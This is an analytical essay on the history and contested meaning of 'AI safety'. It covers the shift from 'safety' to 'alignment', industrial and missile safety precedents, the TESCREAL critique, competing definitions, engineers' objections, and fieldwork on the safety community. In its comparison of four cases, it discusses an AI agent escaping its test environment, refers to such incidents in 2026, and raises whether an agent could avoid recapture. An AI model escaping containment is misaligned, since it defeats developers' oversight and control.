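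Other people switched to "alignment". A contributor to *Who else prefers “AI alignment” to “AI safety”?*, a discussion on LessWrong, traces the term to the phrase "value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, Paul Christiano (one of the six who wrote *Concrete Problems*) used it in 2016, and it spread quickly after a newsletter and the Alignment Forum took the name in 2018. Another contributor explains that "AI safety" had come to include other ethical and security concerns, so people who meant the existential danger needed a different word.

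The meaning of "alignment" then widened as well. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* dates this to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if given a suitable list to continue, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use, and researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what its users want. A company can now call its model well aligned and mean only that it seems to behave as intended. *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefers "alignment" to "safety" but predicts that a new word will soon be needed.

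This sequence counts against the idea that one group controls the vocabulary. People worried about extinction repeatedly chose a term for their work, and each time a larger group concerned with more ordinary problems took over the term. Krueger reports that "AI safety" has since come back into use as shorthand for existential safety, while still covering a wider set of concerns.

### Brakemen, drivers and missiles

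In the 1880s, American railway brakemen often joined two wagons by standing between them and guiding a link into place as the wagons met. Many lost fingers, and some were crushed to death. Automatic couplers existed, but railway companies had little reason to pay for them when courts often held that workers had accepted the dangers of the job. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and better train brakes. Reformers had campaigned for these changes to the equipment, though the companies might have preferred to ask brakemen to be more careful.

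In the early twentieth century, many factory employers ran "safety first" campaigns, with posters telling workers to pay attention. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, studied 526 deaths at work around Pittsburgh for *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) and disputed the common view that careless workers caused nearly all such deaths. Over the next decade most American states passed compensation laws, under which injured workers were paid whoever was at fault but usually lost the right to sue their employer. Companies could then plan for the cost of accidents, and save money by having fewer of them. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, put the responsibility back on individuals by attributing 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts.

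For decades, road safety campaigns in the United States mostly tried to improve drivers. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) instead blamed manufacturers for designs that made crashes more likely and more deadly. The following year, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles.

System safety grew out of aircraft and missile programmes. Aircraft engineers had long relied on flying a design, investigating the crashes and fixing the faults. This method was too dangerous for missiles, several of which blew up in their silos in the early 1960s. The US Air Force began to require contractors to look for hazards before a weapon entered service, and in 1969 the Department of Defense made that a general standard. People who fear superintelligence reason similarly, because they doubt that anyone could learn from the first accident. But nobody knows as much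 about how a superintelligent machine could fail as missile engineers knew about fuel and valves.

The founders of AI safety knew about part of this tradition. Muehlhauser compared MIRI's aims to the methods behind autopilots and Mars rovers. Amodei and colleagues praised engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. The general difficulty, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), is that software safety engineering relies on people having written a program's control structure explicitly, whereas a neural network acquires its own through training and stores it in numbers that people can't read.

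That is a good reason not to copy the old methods wholesale, but it doesn't explain why the new field took so little from the arguments about employers and manufacturers. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by their source in a system's design and training: the wrong objective, too little supervision or poor learning. That scheme has no category for management decisions, such as cutting the testing budget. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for what the technical categories had missed.

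### Does "safety" limit what reformers can ask for?

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks the word "safety" can be a trap. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responded to a speech that Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave at the time of the Bletchley summit. Harris had defined AI safety to include both threats to all of humanity and threats to individuals and communities. Chen thought this was clever politics, because people worried about either kind of threat could support it. But he feared that people who object to surveillance at work, or to companies taking data without paying for it, would get only audits, standards and reporting rules, while the surveillance continued.

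Chen's historical precedent is policing, and he draws on *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made "lawful" violence by the police more legitimate. Reformers then worked for fairer procedures and more professional police forces, and helped build the system that later imprisoned so many people.

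The phrase "safety and security of the person" does appear in *To Secure These Rights*, the 1947 report of Truman's civil rights committee, as the first of four essential rights. But the report also called for an end to segregation and poll taxes and for a law against discrimination at work. Talking about safety did not stop the committee from making much larger demands, so any narrowing must have come later, in what governments carried out.

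The comparison with AI works best where the harm is part of the intended use. If an employer installs software that counts every keystroke, an auditor could confirm that it counts accurately and treats all groups equally, but the employer would still be monitoring workers all day. Chen's worry makes much less sense for a chatbot that gives out a recipe for anthrax, because the people asking for safety in that case want to prevent what technical testing is meant to detect.

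Industrial history is a closer precedent than policing, and it partly supports his argument. Posters about careful workers did draw attention away from employers, and compensation laws gave workers a limited payment in place of the right to sue. But the laws on couplers and cars forced companies to change their products, and campaigners won those laws in the name of safety too. The word was compatible with both weak and strong demands, and the outcome depended on whether a law could govern the decisions of the people who owned and designed the equipment.

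Chen says only that the term "AI safety" may narrow the debate, and a single analogy can't support a stronger claim. The American bureaucracy he feared also had little time to grow, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

### The eugenics genealogy

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres give a harsher history. In a 2024 paper, they asked why so many companies want to build AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they concluded that the values behind much of this goal are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

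"TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

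*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. Early eugenicists tried to "improve" human populations by controlling who had children. From the 1990s a second wave hoped to do this within a single generation, through genetic technology. Gebru and Torres place the seven movements in that second wave for several reasons. All are connected with transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They share members, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that the future holds either paradise or doom. Billionaires sympathetic to them have given tens of billions of dollars. The link between transhumanism and eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 (Globaia, a digest of the paper, gives the same date) and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society.

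Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the race to build AGI, and they turn to AI safety near the end of their paper. They argue that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves protectors of humanity while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that a system meant to do everything can't be safe, because it has no defined use and so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They recommend building systems with well-defined purposes instead.

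The merit of the engineering argument doesn't depend on Huxley. The argument has some force, since testers can't try every use of a general chatbot. But they can test for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, so the claim that a chatbot can't be fully tested is easier to defend than the claim that it can't be safe at all.

The thesis fits some people in AI safety but works badly as a history of the whole field. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom fit most of the seven labels, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a founding text for many safety researchers, discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. But Wiener came to the problem of wrong purposes through war games, and Weld and Etzioni through deleted files, and neither line of thought depends on transhumanism. Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres themselves accept that many people working towards AGI do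 not hold these views.

In a reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes that the label can be useful for showing what opponents have in common, much as a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will shape the whole future. But Brennan objects that Torres uses the label as if everyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI could cause extinction within 30 years.

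James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticise the TESCREAL label from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". The podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times* (Bungacast, 2025) introduces Hughes as the executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They argue that the label turns a complicated set of philosophies into a plot by a Silicon Valley elite. They want a left futurism that corrects these philosophies but keeps their hopes for technology. Their charge of conspiracy thinking goes too far, because pointing out shared members and donors is ordinary history. Their complaint about lumping different philosophies together is stronger and resembles Brennan's.

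*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to their own arguments, tracing their talk of secular religion and promised paradises to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If a doubtful ancestry were enough to refute a view, this history would refute Gebru and Torres's view too.

### What an origin can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The standard formula for correlation, for example, still works despite the repugnant politics of the two men behind it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson, another committed eugenicist, gave it its formula. Likewise, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a powerful system with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous.

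The origins of a belief matter when people hold it mainly on trust. Most people can't assess the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they rely on experts. If many of those experts joined the field because they were already worried, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A history of the field's recruitment and funding could reveal whether this happened. Wiener's claim about wrong purposes requires less trust, because researchers can test it by training a system on a flawed score and watching what it does.

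Tracing the history of a term can also show which alternatives people dropped. "High-assurance" would have led outsiders to ask what had been assured and by whom. "Robust and beneficial" would have led them to ask who benefits, and the 2015 agenda did include unemployment, inequality and privacy. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy and fairness but called accidents "another class of problem". Their paper became a standard reference, and newcomers who learned the field from it would have seen bias as a related but separate subject.

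The early documents also show whose reactions counted. In the 2014 discussion, people asked how a name would sound to officials, mathematicians, AI researchers and technology enthusiasts, but they hardly mentioned the people on whom companies and governments would use AI. One commenter who did wrote that "safe" usually means changing the status quo as little as possible, which suits governments and the well-off, while poorer people would have to accept whatever AI arrived. The comment came from inside the community that Chen's article criticised nine years later.

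A history with a different starting point would focus on different concerns. *Histories of artificial intelligence* links the power of generative AI to an internet that people first imagined as a commons but that became a stockpile of other people's work. In this history, the artists and writers who put their work online have already lost control of it.

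## Conceptual analysis: what should count as safety

A history can explain how "AI safety" came to cover both cleaning robots and human extinction, but it can't settle whether one term ought to cover both. Philosophers and safety engineers have tried to settle that by argument. Their proposals are easiest to compare on particular cases, so consider four:

- A warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand.
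- A hiring model turns away qualified women.
- A chatbot makes a user's depression worse.
- An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, gets out of the closed environment in which its developers were testing it.

Nearly everyone would call the first case a safety failure. People disagree about the other three, and one well-known definition does not clearly cover even the first.

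### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam pointed out that several concepts related to harm, such as trauma, abuse and addiction, had been widening for decades. He called this concept creep. One of his examples is "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. People later applied the word to new kinds of behaviour, such as aggression among adults in offices and in online messages, which is horizontal creep. They also applied it to milder behaviour, such as single incidents and unintended slights, which is vertical creep.

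Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concept of safety has crept in both directions. Their baseline comes from safety science, where standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. "Health" mostly meant physical health, though severe psychological injury also counted. Engineers worried about a pilot's mental overload mainly because it might cause a crash. Fearnley and Habli chose this baseline partly because international standards use it, and partly because many writers describe AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering.

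They find two horizontal additions, systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice is harm that unfair social structures do to whole groups of people. Before it changed its name, Britain's AI Safety Institute listed "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an even wider definition that would include poor working conditions among the people who help produce AI systems.

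The vertical creep is towards emotional wellbeing. Researchers have proposed that safety tests for chatbots check their effect on users' mood, and the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause psychological harm, without defining such harm. Fearnley and Habli cite a study by Qiu and colleagues as showing that more than 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to character chatbots ended up in a worse mental state. But the participants in that study were simulated by language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens to people.

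They attribute the creep mainly to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system follows fixed rules inside a closed site, which limits the kinds of harm it can do, while a chatbot talks privately with millions of people about anything they like.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. As one benefit, they expect risk assessors to consider more kinds of harm and how these combine. They also hope for better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If "safety" could mean many things, developers have to state which harms they have reduced, and for whom.

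Broadening the meaning of safety has caused quarrels within the field and made the word vaguer. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the United Nations' development goals. Others object to the inclusion of existential risk because they don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism. The vagueness also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

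The examples show that people now use "safety" for all these things, but "creep" also implies that one concept spread from a starting point. The baseline concept comes from engineering, while most of the newer uses come from AI researchers, governments and charities. Fearnley and Habli accept in a footnote that they describe a change of setting as well as a change over time. For existential risk, the change of setting seems to matter more. People with a separate concern took over the word, rather than engineers gradually extending their concept to cover extinction. I. J. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in the 1960s, when system safety was still a young discipline, and Luke Muehlhauser was looking for a name for a worry he already had.

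It is also odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since it would consist of a great many deaths. The baseline does not, however, cover the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, a loss of human agency that Fearnley and Habli mention.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was acting director of the White House's science office for part of 2022, thinks the change went the other way. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, a 2024 Semafor article by Reed Albergotti, reports her view that the term always covered a mixture of issues and that some people now want to narrow it. She said that academics and companies' "trust and safety" teams did the early work, and that the British institute then tried to restrict the subject to technical problems with future systems. Trust and safety teams did exist before the institute and dealt with present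 harms such as harassment. But the phrase "trust and safety" has a different history, and the people who made "AI safety" the name of a research field in the 2010s mostly treated bias and privacy as related but separate subjects.

Fearnley and Habli took a firmer position in an earlier draft with eight colleagues, *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). For practical reasons, they recommended that safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm, but that systemic harm should belong to AI ethics. They argued that safety engineers can adapt their methods of assessing risk to a chatbot's effect on its users, with the regulation of social media as a precedent, but doubted that anyone could adapt these methods to the erosion of democracy.

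Under this proposal, the chatbot is a safety case and the hiring model is an ethics case. The distinction is less clear than it looks. If one of the rejected women becomes depressed after her fiftieth automated refusal, part of the harm now counts as a safety problem instead of an ethics problem, even though the hiring model has not changed.

### Lazar and Nelson's question

Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued for a broad meaning of "safety" in a short 2023 article in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" In the opening, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, they point out that large companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce, the forerunner of its institute. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda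 guiding this money was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats an AI system as one part of a larger arrangement of people, organisations and incentives, could limit the dangers.

The article makes two claims, and someone could accept the first but reject the second. The first, about method, is that nobody can judge a system's dangers by examining the technology alone. Safety engineers have little reason to object, since sociotechnical approaches have a long history in their field, as Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* observes. An engineer investigating the crushed hand would ask about the robot's sensors and also about the quotas that made the worker reach past the barrier. The second claim, about scope, is that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

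Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars shows the difference. He wanted manufacturers to prevent crashes, and also to prevent the "second collision", in which the driver hits the inside of the car, with measures such as seat belts. This widened what engineers had to examine, but the harm was still bodily injury. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a standard measure of a classifier's accuracy) uses his example to argue that AI safety should concentrate on harms that already fall mostly on marginalised communities. This claim needs a separate argument because it is about the scope of safety.

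Lazar co-organised a workshop at Stanford in November 2023 to look for one. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes an argument that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented there, based on a mathematical result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several things, but a system maximises a score that includes only some of them. A video site might score viewing time and advertising income but leave out its users' sleep. The system will then reduce their sleep whenever doing so raises the score, and nothing in the score limits how much. Under fairly mild assumptions, there is no limit to how bad the outcome eventually becomes by the person's own standards.

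AI safety researchers use results of this kind to explain why a badly chosen goal is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell suggested imagining that the L things belong to different people. If a system's designers leave out what one group cares about, that group ends up worse off than before, because the system takes from it to serve everyone else. The theorem assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another, so the conclusion may not follow if the excluded group's interests rise and fall with those of the people the designers considered.

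This is a good argument for consulting more people, and even someone who worries only about catastrophe has to take it seriously because it relies on the same mathematics. It gives more support to asking, as Lazar and Nelson do, whose terms to use than to any particular list of harms. Who sets the terms can also make a measurable difference. At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic described asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model his team trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own and was slightly less biased.

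### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the simplest broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on preventing any of the four cases would count. Because the definition classifies research, it provides no standard for when a particular system is safe enough to use.

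They oppose two narrower ideas. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. On the Engineering Conception, a project counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis, to AI.

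Harding and Kirk-Giannini test all three conceptions against their two purposes for a definition. The first is to explain what typical safety projects have in common. Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and some computer scientists build software that detects unusual inputs. These projects share no method, and the second has no special connection with catastrophe, but both aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception also separates problems that have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both were in the text it learned from.

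The other purpose is to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses experts purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. The second and third communities rule out some useful projects before looking at their merits, so the first should prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the objection that the first community would neglect catastrophes by arguing that it would still put work on catastrophe first if that work did the most good.

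The argument about explanation is stronger than the comparison of communities. It fits the counts of research papers, which show little published work mainly about catastrophe, even when the search used a definition built around it. The comparison of communities assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, since a community that ranks projects perfectly by how much harm they prevent will obviously prevent the most harm. A definition can settle who belongs to the field, but it can't make its members rank projects well. To do that, they would have to compare a biased hiring model that thousands of firms use with a small and disputed chance of human extinction, and nobody has a reliable way to make that comparison.

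Specialisation might also work better. Medicine as a whole aims to reduce disease, but a cardiology department that didn't specialise would probably save fewer people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Whether merged teams prevent more harm is a factual question that their thought experiment can't settle.

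Their Safety Conception also depends on what a project aims at, which causes a problem they notice only in the Catastrophic Conception. They object that, under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report the same experiments and only the one that mentions future systems would count as safety research. But if two hospitals pay for identical research on detecting unusual scans, one to protect patients and the other to save staff time, only the first counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception.

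Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a good answer to the charge that their definition is so wide as to be trivial. The definition excludes a lot of work on the ethics of AI, such as whether an authority has the right to let a machine decide at all, or how technology could allow new forms of political representation. It also excludes work whose main aim is justice for people after a system has harmed them. This can have surprising results, since making the hiring model less biased counts as AI safety research, but designing a procedure for the rejected women to challenge its decisions might not.

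### The engineers' complaint

Heidy Khlaaf has a different objection to how AI researchers use the word. She thinks the AI industry took an established engineering term and weakened it. *Computer Says Kill*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, introduces her as an expert in designing safety-critical systems, such as those in power grids and nuclear plants.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the basic mistake is to confuse safety with alignment, which means getting a system to act on human intentions and values. Engineers use the word "requirement" for a statement of what a system is meant to do. Safety concerns the harm a system might cause, including harm it causes while doing exactly what its designers wanted. In one of her examples, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn.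 A safety requirement adds that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches its lane by cutting in front of people meets the first requirement but is unsafe.

A defender of alignment could answer that human values include not causing crashes, so a fully aligned car would not cut in. Khlaaf anticipates this and argues that a complicated system can have effects its designers did not foresee, however good their intentions, so someone still has to look for hazards separately. That seems right, and it applies just as much to people who worry about superintelligence.

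In a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call the industry's redefinitions "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their main concern is military AI. Their best example is the safety case. In established practice, a safety case shows that a system meets a level of risk fixed beforehand. In Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, they write, the safety case helps to set that level. Other companies propose safety cases for the claim that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, but don't say what probability would be low enough. Engineers, by contrast, grade a safety function by how often it may fail when needed, from between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at the lowest of four levels to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at the highest.

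The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, while in AI it usually means trying to get harmful output from a model. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials who know the old meanings will see the familiar words and approve a system with only a "veneer of safety".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) supports part of this complaint. It finds that safety cases for the most advanced AI models treat hazards inconsistently. One definition of catastrophic harm requires "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", and some analyses leave out the lesser harms that a misaligned model could cause. A company could therefore make a successful safety case for a system that injures individual people.

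The complaint is convincing for "safety case" and "red-teaming", because standards and professional practice had given them fairly definite meanings that can be compared with the new ones. It is harder to show that the industry has distorted "safety" itself, since engineers do not agree on its scope either. In Fearnley and Habli's baseline, discrimination was at most a secondary concern, but Khlaaf's own example of a hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. She rates its severity as critical because discrimination could lead to physical or mental injury or to serious errors about many people, criteria that the hiring model could easily meet.

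Khlaaf and Myers West are also too quick to dismiss worries about autonomous systems as speculation. The missile engineers who developed system safety had to look for hazards before the first accident. And the fourth case is no longer hypothetical, because agents got out of test environments in the incidents of 2026.

Khlaaf's remedy borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. Developers would describe the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and assessors would look for hazards within and at the edges of those conditions. This suits the robot and the hiring model, but it is awkward for a chatbot offered for almost any purpose. Khlaaf accepts that without such limits, a general model has too many risks to evaluate.

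### A word that different groups can share

All these writers want people to settle on a better meaning. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli says that quick progress is unlikely without a shared understanding of the term. But Victor Zhenyi Wang, in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), thinks the lack of one can be useful. Wang describes safety as a boundary object, something that several groups use together while each understands it differently.

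The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced this idea in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Trappers, amateur naturalists and professional biologists handled the same animal specimens. A trapper might see a specimen as something to sell, while a biologist might see it as evidence about evolution. They could work together without agreeing on what it was for, as long as everyone labelled it in the same way.

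Wang compares two American documents, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) and California's bill SB 1047. The *Blueprint*, which came out of Nelson's office, calls for "safe and effective systems". Wang reads it as close to conventional safety science because it is about keeping risk acceptable in normal use, and it recommends independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047 was meant to prevent very large models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang concludes that a model could meet either document's standard of safety and fail the other's. For example, a powerful model that passes every weapons test might still treat job applicants unfairly.

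The contrast is real, but two details need correcting. Wang includes protection from discrimination in the Blueprint's idea of safety, but the Blueprint gives discrimination a separate principle, so someone who objects to the hiring model would appeal to that principle rather than the one about safety. Wang also describes the harms in SB 1047 as existential risks. The bill's threshold was $500 million in damage, which is a disaster but far short of human extinction.

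President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a better example of a boundary object. Wang points out that safety in the order seems to cover everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biological weapons. People who disagreed about which of these mattered most could all support the order. Wang also thinks this flexibility is dangerous, because restrictions on selling computer chips to China can pass as a safety measure even though they may increase tension between China and the United States.

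Vagueness helps people form a coalition, but it stops helping when somebody has to apply a rule, because an inspector who tests a model needs to know what to test for. SB 1047 did define the harms it covered, and technology companies and researchers fought over the definitions until California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. So Habli and Wang may both be right, because a speech or a conference can do without the shared definition that a law or a safety test needs. However, Wang's evidence consists of documents, and it would take a study of the people who drafted them to show whether the ambiguity helped them cooperate.

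### The four cases compared

The table applies five of these definitions to the cases. "Hazard analysis" stands for Khlaaf's version of the engineering meaning. Under the Safety Conception, "yes" means that research on preventing the harm would count as AI safety research.

| Case | Safety science baseline | Physical and psychological harm | Hazard analysis | Catastrophic Conception | Safety Conception |
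|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crushes a hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hiring model rejects women | No | Only if it damages someone's health | Yes, if it could lead to injury or serious errors | No | Yes |
| Chatbot worsens depression | Only if the injury is severe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent leaves its test environment | Yes, if it could harm people, property or the environment | Yes, if it could harm people or property | Yes, as a hazard | Yes, as a warning about loss of control | Yes |

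Under the Catastrophic Conception, the crushed hand is not a safety matter, though most people would think of it first. The escaped agent is the only case that every definition can include, even if it harmed nobody. Engineers would want to investigate it as a near miss, like two aircraft passing too close, while people who fear catastrophe would want to find out whether a more capable agent could do the same thing and avoid recapture.

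The robot case also becomes more complicated if the robot works properly. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds research on engineering safety. They found that robots can reduce physical danger in hazardous industries, but studies in China, the United States and Germany also link exposure to robots with depression and substance abuse. Fear of losing one's job might explain some of these correlations. If the link is causal, a factory that installs robots becomes safer under the baseline definition, but under a definition that includes psychological harm, its managers would have to weigh fewer injuries against more depression.

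### Empty words and harms without an owner

Critics of a broad meaning of "safety" say it makes the word empty. Albergotti asked readers of Semafor to imagine that the American agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off workers. This worry seems exaggerated for the name of a research field. "Medicine" covers everything from broken legs to schizophrenia and is still a useful word. The Safety Conception also excludes enough to be meaningful.

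The worry is much more serious when a company says that its product is safe. Read broadly, this claim means that the product poses no unacceptable risk of injury, discrimination, distress or catastrophe, and no set of tests could support that. In practice the company would test for some of these harms and let customers assume that it had dealt with the rest. Companies could avoid this by naming the harm, much as the ISO/IEC guide advises, because others can check a claim such as "We tested this model for help with biological weapons."

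People who favour a broad meaning often fear that a narrow one would leave some harms without anyone responsible for them. That depends on which other institutions exist. In Albergotti's example, the women whom the hiring model rejected could complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a separate US agency that deals with discrimination at work, without calling the model unsafe. Peter Kyle similarly argued that other government programmes would deal with bias. His argument is reasonable as long as those programmes have enough money and staff.

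The user with depression has less protection. Fearnley and Habli note that the law has no settled definition of psychological harm, and a regulator of medical products may have no authority over a chatbot that its maker sells as a companion. The escaped agent presents a similar problem, because factory inspectors have no reason to inspect a software company's test servers. These two cases are the best practical reasons to widen "safety" beyond physical injury, since older institutions are least likely to deal with them.

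Broadening the meaning of "safety" can also make the wrong people responsible for reducing a harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* observes that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models. If safety included discrimination in hiring, and these companies' safety teams still did most of the safety work, machine learning engineers would decide what counts as a fair way to choose an employee.

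## Fieldwork on the AI safety community

People who join a company's safety team often already have an idea of what counts as a safety problem. To find out where that idea comes from, several researchers have studied the websites, grants and contests through which people enter the field, and have interviewed some of those who stayed.

The best-known study is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked together at Princeton. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its idea of safety reaches people who have never heard of the community.

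### From a list of grants to a culture

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea of an epistemic culture, meaning the practices and institutions by which a community decides what it knows. For *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she spent years observing particle physicists and molecular biologists. The physicists spent much of their effort understanding the errors in their detectors, while biologists whose procedure failed tended to vary it until something worked. Both groups were doing respectable science, so saying a field has an epistemic culture does not imply its results are wrong.

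In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was funding a lot of AI safety work through a charity called the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed explains in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that she and her colleagues began by looking at the fund's grantees to see who did this work. Many people in the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and they tended to read the same books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

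A fund run by effective altruists will mostly support people close to effective altruism, so a study that starts from its grantees will probably make the field look more unified than it is. Even some grantees did not share the donors' ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some were computer science professors who used the money to get out of a semester's teaching and never looked into the ideology behind it.

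The study also has no comparison group. Knorr Cetina compared two sciences, but Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out the AI ethics community to describe one group in detail. Economists also have a canon, circulate papers before review and hire through a small network, so a reader can't tell which of these habits are specific to AI safety. The critics Silva and Oduro have since stretched the term "epistemic community" to cover researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance. They say that a commitment to long-term and catastrophic risk unites these researchers, although they found very few safety papers mainly about catastrophe in their own count.

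### How newcomers learn what safety is

Ahmed and her colleagues describe four areas in which the community both recruits people and produces knowledge. The first is online community-building, including career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation rooted in effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. In Overthink, Ahmed recalls it arguing for AI safety on the grounds that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. A student who follows that advice also learns to define safety as whatever the ethics researchers have left undone. Biased hiring software would rank low because other people already study it, even if it does great harm.

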